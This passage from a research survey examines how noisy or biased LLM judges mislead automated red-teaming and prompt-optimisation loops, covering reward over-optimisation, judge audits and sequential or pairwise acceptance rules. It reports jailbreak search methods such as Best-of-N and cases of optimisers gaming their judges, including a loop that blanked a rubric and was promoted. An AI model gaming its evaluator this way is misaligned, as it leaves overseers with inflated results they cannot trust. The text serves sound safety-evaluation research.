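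Drawing a new selection set in each generation prevents the incumbent's earlier luck from carrying over. But in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it, the loops made 33 replacements instead of 16 and ended with a smaller real gain, 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This evidence is weak because there were only three runs of each kind.

Stricter rules for accepting new versions improved individual decisions. With 16 fresh questions, a rule that adopted any higher-scoring version lowered held-out accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision. A rule that used earlier pilot runs to shrink the measured gains did 0.77 points better, mainly because it adopted a version in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. Even so, 59% of the versions it adopted were worse than the ones they replaced.

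Over complete runs, the same rule ended 2.1 points below adopting whichever version scored higher. A rule that picked a version on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant. Requiring a statistically significant gain lowered results on TREC by 7.4 and 12.3 points, because 16 questions were too few to confirm most real improvements.

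Newer models had the same problem. When Qwen3.5-4B started from a good instruction for TREC and used 16 questions, the reported gain averaged 14.8 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. For GEPA, a separate prompt optimiser, the reported gain from its own strong starting prompt was 25 points, of which 1.6 were real.

Hu and Tang audited the reported gains by testing the starting instruction and a late one on 64 questions that the loop had never used. For loops with 16 selection questions, the audit removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The audit doesn't improve the search, and the remaining error was about as large as the average real gain.

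### Two other searches that tested candidates again

In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) used an evolutionary search to combine small language models into pipelines that write and repair code. The search tested each pipeline once per generation on 25 problems. On the full 164-problem benchmark, four pipelines' average scores over five runs were 5% to 7% lower than their single-run scores.

Selection during the search can't explain why scores fell for three of the four pipelines, because those three were baselines that the search had not selected. The search results are more direct evidence for McAndrews's conclusion that a search based on single tests selects "lucky genomes". The best pipeline from one search run solved 21 of its 25 problems (84%), but averaged only 60% on the full benchmark over five runs. The choice of problems could also explain some of this difference.

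In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve written rules for a team of hostile agents in a simulated world. The rules scored higher the more they reduced the other team's performance. With two simulated games per test, the score peaked at 0.871 in generation 5 and fell to 0.508 by generation 30. With five games, the score did not decline late in the run and ended at 0.825.

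Kumar and colleagues attribute the decline partly to noise and partly to the model that wrote the rules, which kept adding productive activities that the score did not reward. A run with two games per test and 60 generations reached 0.917 in generation 23 before falling to 0.516, so the extra time only delayed the decline. Each peak is the highest of many noisy scores, so measuring from it exaggerates the fall. In the original run, the average score fell from 0.716 over the first five generations to 0.508 over the last five. They did not measure how much results vary between independent runs, so some of the difference between two and five games per test could be chance.

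### What carries over to pairwise verdicts

All of these loops used scores, and the luck came from the choice of questions, the code that the models happened to write or the course of a simulated game, rather than from a judge comparing two responses. The luck in these experiments is therefore more like luck in the target's response than luck in the verdict.

The accept-step calculation applies to pairwise verdicts because it depends only on the judge's accuracy and the share of candidates that are better. Hu and Tang's finding that improvements become rare probably applies too, although their percentages come from small models rewriting instructions. The figures for score inflation in points do not apply, because a pairwise loop has no stored score to inflate.

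Random verdict errors also cause a different kind of failure in a pairwise loop. If all candidates were equally good, a score-driven loop would make fewer and fewer replacements, because lucky scores would raise the stored score that later candidates had to beat. A pairwise judge that guessed would keep making replacements. In this way, a pairwise loop resembles Hu and Tang's loops with fresh questions. They prove that if every candidate is worse than the incumbent by the same amount, a loop with fresh questions declines steadily while each replacement appears to be a gain.

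Lock-in can still occur through the stored response. It could be prevented by asking the target for a new response to the incumbent's prompt before each contest, which would add only one call to the seven in each of Rainbow Teaming's iterations. But a good prompt could then lose its cell because the target happened to refuse once. Both risks would be smaller if the archive kept several responses to each prompt, much as Flageat and colleagues' method keeps all of a solution's test results.

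## What selection does to systematic judging errors

Repeating a judgment usually corrects a random error, but a systematic error, such as a preference for a confident tone, recurs every time, so repeated votes make it more decisive. Suppose a candidate prompt produces a response that is half a unit less harmful on the Bradley-Terry scale than the incumbent's, but its tone adds one unit to its apparent harm. The candidate wins 62% of single verdicts. It wins 72% of contests decided by a majority of five independent calls, and about 90% with 25 calls, because the extra calls reduce the noise that sometimes let the better prompt win.

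A search also passes on traits that benefit from systematic judging errors. If the judge overrates the harm of confident answers, it will tend to favor a prompt that leads the target to answer in a confident tone. Rewritten versions of that prompt will often produce the same tone and benefit from the same error, whereas a prompt that wins through random error passes no such advantage to its descendants.

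The damage grows as the real differences between candidates shrink. Suppose apparent harm equals true harm plus half the strength of a surface feature,

J = H + 0.5F,

where H and F are independent and each has a variance of 1. By the shrinkage formula in the previous section, harm accounts for 1/(1 + 0.25) = 80% of a winner's apparent lead and the feature for the other 20%. If the variance in harm falls to 0.1, because most candidates now work about equally well, harm's share falls to 0.1/0.35 = 29%. The judge is the same as before, but the search is now selecting mainly for the feature.

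### Goodhart's law and the over-optimisation curve

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. It is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Reward hacking is one way this happens. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls.

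Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the foundational measurement of how selection affects systematic judging errors in language models. They studied reward models, which learn from pairwise preferences to score responses. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to supply the "gold" score. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences, then selected responses by proxy score and checked the winners' gold scores.

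One of their selection methods was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the amount of selection by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of selected responses has moved from the original one:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The highest of n scores falls at quantile u of the original distribution with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the formula above is the average logarithm of that density. It gives 0.19 for two responses, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000, so each equal increase takes many more samples than the last. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the formula is an upper bound on the divergence and not always its exact value. For example, if a target always gives the same refusal, choosing among 1,000 copies changes nothing, so the true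 divergence is zero.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd).

Here α is the rate at which selection first improves the gold score, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels the improvement. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If it peaked when selecting the best of 10 responses, the whole gain would be gone when selecting from about 740. The proxy score kept rising after the gold score peaked. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with n up to 60,000.

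Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more training data gave better gold scores. Using a larger model to write the responses hardly changed where the peak came.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after extra length stops helping. Independent, normally distributed noise added to the gold score can't explain the fall, because selection would produce the winner's curse but the expected gold score would still rise with the proxy score. A person or a model can also write text deliberately to mislead a judge, adding errors beyond those that ordinary selection finds.

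The curve's shape probably carries over to red teaming better than its numbers do. One reason is that the gold standard was another model. Another is that a search loop builds on its own winners, which best-of-n sampling doesn't do. Reinforcement learning also builds each step on the one before, and it needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak and to pass it. A developer therefore can't convert a number of loop iterations into a position on the best-of-n curve.

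Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. With M training comparisons and a KL budget of K, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Selecting harder than log M therefore brings little or no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Collecting a million comparisons instead of a thousand doubles log M but raises the ceiling by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted the experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. A judge that works from written instructions has no obvious M, but the result suggests that what a judge has learned about harm limits how much selection its verdicts can support.

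### When more selection stops helping

Whether true quality rises, levels off or falls under heavy selection depends on the judge's largest errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a score as the true value plus an error, and analyses how the true value of accepted items changes as the selector raises the score threshold.

With light-tailed errors, such as those on a bell curve, huge errors are so rare that a very high score still indicates high true value. If these errors are independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, selection can keep raising the true value of the selected items indefinitely. With heavy-tailed errors, huge errors are much more common, and an extreme score is nearly always the result of one enormous error. If the errors are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value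 does, the expected true value of the selected items falls back to the average of the unselected ones. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. This doesn't contradict the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, because light tails protect the true value only if the errors are independent of it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that real errors are not independent. In one of their examples, the judge makes large errors, but only on middling items. Those items then get the highest scores, so even very strict selection picks them.

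*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to best-of-n sampling when true quality has an upper limit. With normally distributed errors, the winner's true quality approaches that limit as n grows. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat thicker tails, it levels off below the limit, and with heavy-tailed errors it eventually returns to the average before selection. If the errors vary most among the worst responses, even normally distributed errors can make the winner worse than a random pick. In one simulated setting where selection made the results worse, the scores still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

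These results are relevant to pairwise judges because best-of-n depends only on the judge's ranking of the responses, not on their scores. If a judge's verdicts are repeatable and free of cycles, and a cell's candidates all come from one distribution, the cell ends up with the response the judge ranks highest, as in best-of-n.

This example shows how a very accurate judge can fail. Suppose harm is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge ranks responses perfectly by harm, except that it places the 1% with a certain feature above all others and chooses among those at random. The last three columns give the average true harm of the winning response.

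| Responses compared | Chance that at least one has the feature | Perfect judge | Flawed judge, feature unrelated to harm | Flawed judge, responses with the feature average −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 26% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 63% | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 240 | 91% | 2.8 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

On random pairs, the flawed judge would be right more than 98% of the time. A validation set of 100 pairs would include about two with the feature, so the judge's accuracy would look excellent. But after 240 comparisons, about the number made in a typical Rainbow Teaming cell, the feature would decide the result nine times out of ten. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that a flaw in the top share δ of the ranking has little effect until the number of candidates approaches 1/δ, so good results from a small pool can't guarantee good results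 from a larger one.

For binary outcomes, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a rough formula for the turning point. In terms of harm, suppose a judge's scores for harmful responses average μ_h with standard deviation σ_h, its scores for harmless ones average μ_0 with standard deviation σ_0, and both follow bell curves. If harmful responses score higher on average but the scores of harmless ones are more spread out, the best harmless response catches up with the best harmful one at about

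n* = exp( (μ_h − μ_0)² / (2(σ_0 − σ_h)²) ).

With averages one unit apart, n* is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 260 if they differ by 0.3. A modest change in how consistently the judge scores harmless responses can therefore determine whether a run of a few hundred comparisons helps or backfires.

Evidence from real reward models is less alarming. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, and found that failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation. A separate test on mathematics problems showed a clearer failure when one reward model scored answers without being given the questions. Accuracy peaked at 4 candidates instead of 64, and had fallen by 6 percentage points by 256. Rainbow Teaming's judge also receives responses without their prompts. But the failure in the mathematics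 test disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question, so the unfamiliar format may have caused it rather than the missing information.

Theorists also disagree about how severe the worst case is for best-of-n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting too strongly on an imperfect score must eventually reduce true quality. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for one broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, best-of-n avoids the most severe form of catastrophic Goodhart because the score can grow only slowly with n. This limit on the score's growth doesn't guarantee that a higher score means a better response.

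### An audit of judges on attack outputs

The largest human check of harm judges under these conditions is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used five methods to put 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark to four open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. One method sent the requests unaltered, one searched for prompts without a judge's feedback, and two used a judge's feedback to steer their search. The fifth, Best-of-N, sent up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each request and kept the response a judge rated most harmful.

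The StrongREJECT classifier then screened all the responses, and people labelled only those it had flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and paid annotators to label another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. (The paper's introduction gives 6,442, apparently by mistake.) The labels rated how fully the model complied, from 1 for an outright refusal to 5 for full compliance, and 3 or more counted as harmful. They did not measure whether the model's instructions would work. When the researchers reviewed 90 annotation assignments, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

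Of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged, people rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. The percentages printed beside these counts are swapped. The counts fit the paper's statement that labels became less common from 1 to 5. By these counts, people rated 78% of the flagged responses harmless.

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, chosen so that half were harmful for every combination of model and attack method. Guessing would score 50%. The judges averaged 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures), and the HarmBench classifier scored as low as 45% on one combination. Changing the threshold for calling a response harmful didn't help much. One judge, JailJudge, gave a random harmful response from Llama 3.1 8B a higher score than a random harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack method, and a judge in a pairwise loop has to make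 a similar comparison.

These errors changed which attack looked best. An evaluation usually counts a request as a success if the judge flags any of the responses to it, which favours methods that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, a method that makes one attempt gains almost nothing, while a method that makes 10,000 attempts is almost certain to record a success. In the paper's main example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the methods compared, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed.

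In several attacks followed from early to late steps, neither human ratings of harm nor the judges' scores clearly rose. One explanation is that these methods mainly get past the target's refusal without making the resulting content more harmful. The labelled set couldn't show the gain from getting past refusals, because StrongREJECT had already screened most of them out.

The judges' mistakes also overlapped. One judge was right on 54% of responses overall, but on only 17% of those that the other three had all misjudged. If their errors had been independent, the two figures would have been about the same. For several types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

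The near-chance result applies to a difficult subset, because the screening removed the plain refusals that most attack attempts end in and that judges recognise easily. The screening also excluded any harmful responses that StrongREJECT had missed, so the corrected success rates correct for false alarms but not for missed successes. None of the four judges was a frontier model. All four classified single responses, and a pairwise judge could do better or worse on the same material. Still, a red-teaming archive consists entirely of responses that some judge has favoured, so it is more like this screened set than an ordinary mix of answers.

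### A more favourable human check

Another human check gave a much better result. Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRed*, used the HarmBench classifier to steer an evolutionary search over red-teaming programs. They then asked five annotators to label 200 randomly chosen pairs of a request and a response, and compared the classifier with the majority. Its precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered successful attacks, was 0.91. The published rates imply these counts:

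| | Judge: success | Judge: failure |
|---|---|---|
| People: success | 138 | 10 |
| People: failure | 13 | 39 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that their search produced real attacks and did not merely exploit the judge. StrongREJECT, which had not guided the search, also scored their results well above those of competing methods.

The high precision depends partly on how many responses were harmful. People considered 74% of the sample successful, which left only 52 harmless responses that the judge could wrongly flag. It flagged 13 of them, or 25%. If only 10% of responses were harmful and the judge made errors at the same rates, its precision would be 29%. The two studies therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. A judge that raises many false alarms does little damage when attacks often succeed, but it will fill an archive with false successes when the target nearly always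 resists. This problem will become more common as targets become safer.

### When the same judge steers and reports

In *REPRO*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) discuss a related weakness in their own evaluation, which reported a 100% success rate on every target. The same judge scored candidates during the search and decided the final result, and the search stopped as soon as the judge accepted a response. Any response it wrongly accepted therefore counted as a success, and the search never returned to that behaviour. They point out that these errors accumulate in the success rate instead of averaging out.

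Alotaibi and Ahmed report two checks that offer some reassurance. On 365 replies, their judge agreed substantially with two others and was the stricter one in most disagreements. But the replies came from only 5 of the 36 targets, and agreement was much weaker on one of the newer models. They also re-scored the accepted responses using the published instructions of two benchmarks and again got 100%. They concede that this second check "cannot bound the false-discovery rate" of a search steered by the judge under test.

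Accepted responses are the right place to look for false successes. But the check lacked a grader whose errors were independent of the judge's, since new instructions don't necessarily remove a shared blind spot. Alotaibi and Ahmed call for a trusted evaluator that plays no part in the search, and for human labels on the same sample.

### An optimiser that learned its judge's vocabulary

In a September 2026 report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes a search that found a judge's weakness without any information about where it was. One language model, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrote the instructions of an agent that reviewed commercial contracts, and a judge checked whether the agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers. The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms, and the optimiser began to open every explanation with a fixed passage full of them.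 The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects in contracts.

Other faults also steered the search. An error in loading the data had marked some non-compliant contracts as compliant, so the agent seemed wrong whenever it flagged missing tax clauses. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. In another loop, the optimiser replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, which made the judge's output unreadable, and the software substituted a middling score of 3 for everything. Because people's scores were also mostly near the middle, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop promoted the broken version.

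Wahi also tuned a judge of code quality until its scores exactly matched human scores on 80% of 15 code directories. On the full set of 54, the match was 51.9%, which implies about 41% on the other 39 if the full set includes the 15. But people had scored only those 15, and a model tuned to imitate human scorers had labelled the rest, so the 51.9% mostly measures agreement between two models. Four attempts to correct the judge by rewriting its rubric did not improve it.

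The evidence comes from private systems built on one family of models, with single runs and mostly small test sets. It shows that these failures happen in practice, but not how often.

### Where a pairwise harm loop might drift

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how the surface features of responses change over a long run steered by pairwise harm verdicts. The closest evidence is indirect. Rainbow Teaming's score-driven version exploited its classifier, and Wahi's optimiser exploited a judge of explanations. What follows is inferred from the biases described in earlier sections.

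Most of the judges Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested would probably push a loop towards blunt responses, and some towards long ones as well. A judge that rewards an assertive tone, as the models in Tripathi and colleagues' experiments did, would favour confident instructions over hesitant ones. None of these judges can test whether the instructions work. Together, these biases would tend to favour long, confident, unapologetic responses that look dangerous, whether or not anyone could use them.

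Style may also pass between prompts more easily than substance. A prompt can include an explicit request for a tone or format, and a rewritten version can keep that request while changing the topic. The accuracy of the target's instructions depends on the target's knowledge of the subject, so a descendant prompt in another risk category may elicit the same tone without the same accuracy.

This could happen even in an archive with many cells. The archive's categories keep the topics and attack styles varied, but the same judge decides every cell, and a prompt from one cell can be the parent of a prompt in another. The whole archive could therefore drift in one direction while still looking diverse.

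The drift would be hard to detect from the loop's own records. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, over-optimisation appeared as a gap between two curves. A pairwise loop has no score to plot, and its log would show each new incumbent beating the one before, whether harm was rising or only the surface features were.

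## Acceptance rules, repeated comparisons and independent checks

A team can make a search loop less sensitive to judging errors by changing how much evidence a replacement needs, which responses the judge compares, or what a verdict decides. These changes mostly reduce random error. The team needs evidence from outside the loop to find systematic errors.

### Waiting for a clear lead

Rainbow Teaming's judge votes four times on every pair, however hard the pair is to judge. A sequential rule instead collects verdicts one at a time and stops when either response leads by a set number of votes. The idea comes from the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

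In the earlier example, the judge is right 80% of the time, its errors are independent, and 10% of candidates are better than the incumbent. The odds that a candidate is better therefore start at 1 to 9. Each verdict for the candidate multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each verdict against it divides them by 4. Opposite verdicts cancel out, so the odds depend only on the candidate's lead, which is the number of verdicts for it minus the number against it. A lead of one gives odds of 4 to 9, or a 31% probability that the candidate is better. A lead of two gives 64%, and a lead of three gives 88%.

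If the judge is right with probability p, the better response reaches a lead of k first with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

This holds because flipping every vote in a run that ends with the better response ahead by k gives a run that ends with the worse one ahead by k, and the original run is always (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the flipped one.

| Lead required | Better candidates accepted | Worse candidates accepted | Improvements among those accepted | Average verdicts per contest |
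|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 31% | 1 |
| 2 | 94% | 6% | 64% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 88% | 4.8 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 97% | 6.6 |

A fixed majority vote would need 11 verdicts on every pair to match the accuracy that a lead of three reaches with about five.

Most candidates are worse than the incumbent, so the loop can save calls by rejecting a candidate as soon as it falls behind. If acceptance still required a lead of three, 88% of accepted candidates would be improvements and contests would average 1.8 verdicts, but the loop would discard a quarter of the candidates that are better than the incumbent.

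The required lead grows as a search progresses. Once only 1% of candidates are better, a lead of three gives 39% confidence, and it takes a lead of five to pass 90%.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, in over a million moves. The model voted on each move separately, and the final solution had no errors. The method requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded badly formed replies, because a formatting error can signal faulty reasoning that other votes might share.

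Shared errors are a bigger problem for a judge of harm. Suppose a surface feature always misleads the judge on 10% of pairs, and the judge is right 89% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 80%, and a lead of one still gives 31% confidence. But a lead of three gives only 50%, and a longer lead does not raise that figure. Extra votes also add nothing if the judge always repeats its answer. Changing the order and wording between calls makes the votes more independent, although a judge misled by an apology will probably make the same mistake under most wordings.

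### Choosing opponents with duelling bandits

A win over the incumbent is a result against only one opponent, however many votes decide it. Suppose instead that a cell holds four equally harmful responses, and a candidate must beat at least three of them, with one verdict per opponent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a candidate one unit less harmful than the stored responses would succeed 6% of the time, compared with 27% if it faced only one of them. A candidate one unit more harmful would succeed 71% of the time, compared with 73%. Requiring three wins in four independent verdicts against one incumbent would also give 6% and 71%, but if the judge misread that incumbent, all four verdicts could be affected. With four opponents, misreading one stored response affects only one verdict, although misreading the candidate can still affect all four.

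Comparing every pair takes too many calls, so some systems treat the choice of pairs as a duelling-bandit problem. In an ordinary bandit problem, a gambler must find the best of several slot machines while playing the bad ones as little as possible. In the duelling version, the gambler learns only which of two machines did better. The ideal choice is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others more than half the time. If the preferences form a cycle, there may be no such option, and a common substitute is the Copeland winner, the option that beats the most others.

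Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, applied this to finding good instructions for a task without an answer key. Each round has these steps:

1. For every prompt, the program counts how many others it might plausibly beat, using an optimistic estimate of each win rate. The estimate is the observed rate plus a margin that shrinks as the pair meets more often.
2. Among the prompts with the highest count, it draws a random plausible win rate for each pairing and picks the prompt that wins the most pairings.
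3. It picks an opponent from those whose result against that prompt is still uncertain, again using random draws, and favours the one that looks most likely to win.
4. The judge compares the two prompts' outputs on a batch of inputs, in random order, and the program records the wins.

The program also periodically rewrites the current leading prompt to create new ones. Its random draws occasionally select prompts with few results for testing, but rarely select those that have clearly lost.

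On 13 of 16 reasoning tasks, this bandit method found the most accurate prompt of any label-free method. A competing method, SPO, compares two prompts per round and immediately eliminates the loser, much as Rainbow Teaming's loop does. On a task about working out who is lying, accuracy was 81.8% with SPO's prompts and 94.2% with the bandit's. Wu and colleagues suggest that eliminating the loser immediately makes SPO fragile when verdicts are noisy. The bandit's way of choosing pairs accounted for only part of the benefit. On four question-answering tasks, it beat random pairing by 0.04 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale after 15 rounds.

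The method's results depended heavily on the judge. In a test with 20 fixed prompts, the method found the best one by round 4 when the judge was perfect. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge on a geometry task, the leading prompt stayed around sixth to eighth place. When two prompts gave different answers to a geometry question, Llama picked the right answer only 59% of the time, compared with 87% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With Claude as the judge, the method overtook SPO on that task.

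### Fitting scores during the search

The prompt optimiser keeps a separate win record for every pair of candidates. *Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead fits one Bradley-Terry score per candidate, so a result against one opponent also changes the predictions for other opponents. It improves answers to a single problem, using the same language model to write and judge them.

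The program starts with a pool of answers and fits scores to all the verdicts so far. A statistical prior pulls each score towards zero, which keeps an undefeated answer's score finite. The fit gives each score an average and a standard deviation. The program then draws a random score for every answer from its distribution and pairs up the answers with the highest draws, so it can choose an answer because its estimated score is high or because that score is very uncertain. After the judging, the program picks parents in a similar way, adds some recent, barely tested answers, and shows them all to the model with their scores so that it can generate new answers. The program stops comparing any answer whose optimistic estimate is below the highest pessimistic estimate among all the answers.

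The judge compares each pair in both orders, and the program discards the verdicts that disagree. This removes a constant order effect from the fit, but it also discards useful evidence, because a split verdict suggests that the two answers are close.

Karlekar and colleagues report that Duel-Evolve reached 94% accuracy on a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, at least 20 points above the best alternative. It solved 37.4% of programming problems, over 12 points more than other iterative methods, including Feedback Descent. The comparison with Feedback Descent somewhat favours Duel-Evolve, because Duel-Evolve writes 12 or 40 new answers per generation while Feedback Descent revises a single incumbent. Picking the best of many independent answers with the same pairwise judge also did fairly well on the programming problems. Karlekar and colleagues warn that Duel-Evolve will amplify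 systematic biases in the judge, such as a preference for confidence over correctness.

Elo ratings are a simpler way to combine results. *AutoSG* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to choose among computer-written optimisation programs that would take too many resources to run. The judge reads the code of two programs and names the better one. Every program first goes through a minimum number of comparisons, and later rounds favour pairs with similar ratings. The tournament skips a pair if the ratings are far apart and their uncertainty ranges don't overlap.

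The tournament took 63.64% of the matches that a full round-robin would need, and Gu and colleagues report that it reliably picked a top-performing program in nine runs. But a program's uncertainty range shrinks by a fixed 5% after each match, whatever the result, so it doesn't measure how consistent the program's results are. The tournament also chose from a fixed pool. Repeating the cycle of rewriting and judging nine more times made no significant difference on 13 of 15 test problems.

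A red team could use any of these methods only if each cell of the archive held several prompts. If a cell held five and the judge compared each candidate with all five in both orders, it would give ten verdicts per candidate instead of the four in Rainbow Teaming. With the extra verdicts, the team could detect cycles and estimate how much responses differ in harmfulness, but it would still need separate verdicts on random pairs to measure the judge's reliability.

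### Using the verdict only as a gate

In Rainbow Teaming, one verdict determines both which prompt stays in the archive and which prompt the search can build on. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a design that can separate these decisions.

One method modifies existing programs that improve an AI agent by rewriting its instructions or code. A language model judge compares the outputs of the old and new versions on three examples, and the new version enters a pool if it wins at least two. The old version stays in the pool too, so a wrong verdict adds a bad version without removing a good one. The Adaptive Focus variant uses scores on 12 to 30 labelled examples to choose which version to modify next. The Soft Elo variant uses ratings based on the judge's verdicts instead, so its search uses no labels.

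The main experiment compared Liu and colleagues' six variants with GEPA, which uses task scores throughout, on five model configurations and four tasks. Adaptive Focus beat GEPA in 17 of the 20 cases, Soft Elo did so in 12 and the plain gate in 11. Liu and colleagues emphasise that the best variant in each case matched or beat GEPA, but picking the best of six noisy results tends to overstate performance.

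Soft Elo was also erratic, scoring 57.6%, 68.4% and 61.2% in three repeat runs on one task where GEPA scored 77%. The 17 wins for Adaptive Focus, the design that kept an outside signal for choosing parents, are more convincing.

The experiments on code gave similar results. With no other signal, the gate beat the full-reward baseline in 4 of 10 comparisons. When the task's own evaluator chose the parents, the gate won 6, including all four on a circle-packing problem. The gate with no other signal also beat a version that scored candidates one at a time in 8 of 10 comparisons, with one tie. This is some evidence that comparing candidates works better than scoring them, although that version also used its scores to choose the parents.

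Liu and colleagues tried judges from two other model families and got broadly similar results. They also found that the gain disappears when the judge can't reliably tell the two versions apart.

In Adaptive Focus, a language model picks the judge's criterion from three options every ten iterations. Over a run, its choices tended to shift from accuracy towards an overall impression that includes clarity and formatting. A similar shift would need monitoring in a search for harm, because the judge would give more weight to surface features late in the run, when differences in harm are smallest.

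### Breaking the question into criteria

In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that a judge can steer evolution if the program first turns a vague goal into specific requirements. One agent breaks the user's request into yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a chart has a title. Another writes solutions, and a judge checks each solution against the criteria and suggests corrections. A solution's fitness is the share of criteria it meets.

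The criteria for harm could include whether the response does what the prompt asked, gives specific steps and covers everything essential. Adding up the marks in a fixed way gives each response one score, so the rankings can't form cycles. But many responses would tie, and scores would again hit a ceiling once a response met every criterion.

With three rounds of evolution and four solutions per round, the share of requirements met on a software benchmark rose from 48.5% to 61.9%. The best competing system met 39.9%. On a test of complex instructions, 95% of answers met every constraint, compared with 72% when the same model made a single attempt.

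These results support the argument less strongly than they appear to. The judge also supplied the final scores on at least two of the four benchmarks. On the software benchmark, the share of tasks solved completely fell from 3.64% to 1.82% during evolution, although with so few successes the change may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues report no version in which the judge gave an overall verdict, so the experiment can't show how much the criteria helped. The written suggestions did matter, since the average score for charts fell from 59.9 to 54.3 without them.

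None of the experiments on bandits, tournaments, gates or criteria involved attacks on a model. In most of the tasks, researchers could check the final result against answers or tests, and a response that looked better usually was better. An attack can produce responses that only look dangerous, and a response may contain instructions to the judge. Some judges may refuse to compare dangerous material. Most of these searches were also short, so they were less likely to exploit rare flaws in the judge than the hundreds of contests in one Rainbow Teaming cell would be. The statistical methods for combining noisy verdicts should transfer to red teaming, but the reported gains may not.

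### Judges and people outside the loop

A held-out judge can show whether the winners score well only with the judge that selected them. Wu and colleagues had used the same Llama model to choose prompts and to score the answers, so they had four models from other families score stored answers from ten of their prompts and ten of SPO's. Their method led SPO by 0.18 points with the original judge and by 0.09 to 0.20 with the others. They also showed ten people 20 pairs of answers on which the Llama scores differed, and on average 87% of the people preferred the answer with the higher score.

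Agreement between judges from different model families is less reassuring in safety testing, where judges can make the same mistakes, as they did in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. In that audit, even the average of the judges' scores had no clear relationship with human ratings. A held-out judge also stops being independent if the team keeps adjusting the loop until that judge rates the results favorably.

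Human labels are the stronger check, but the labeled sample has to be random. If people look only at the most striking winners, they can't estimate how many of the other winners are actually harmful. The labels should also cover some rejected candidates, to find dangerous responses the loop wrongly discarded.

The team should also send each winning prompt to the target again. Ten new responses to each of Rainbow Teaming's 100 prompts would add 1,000 responses to the roughly 24,000 that a run generates. The share of a prompt's new responses that are harmful measures how reliably it elicits harm, and the stored response that won the cell should not count towards that share.

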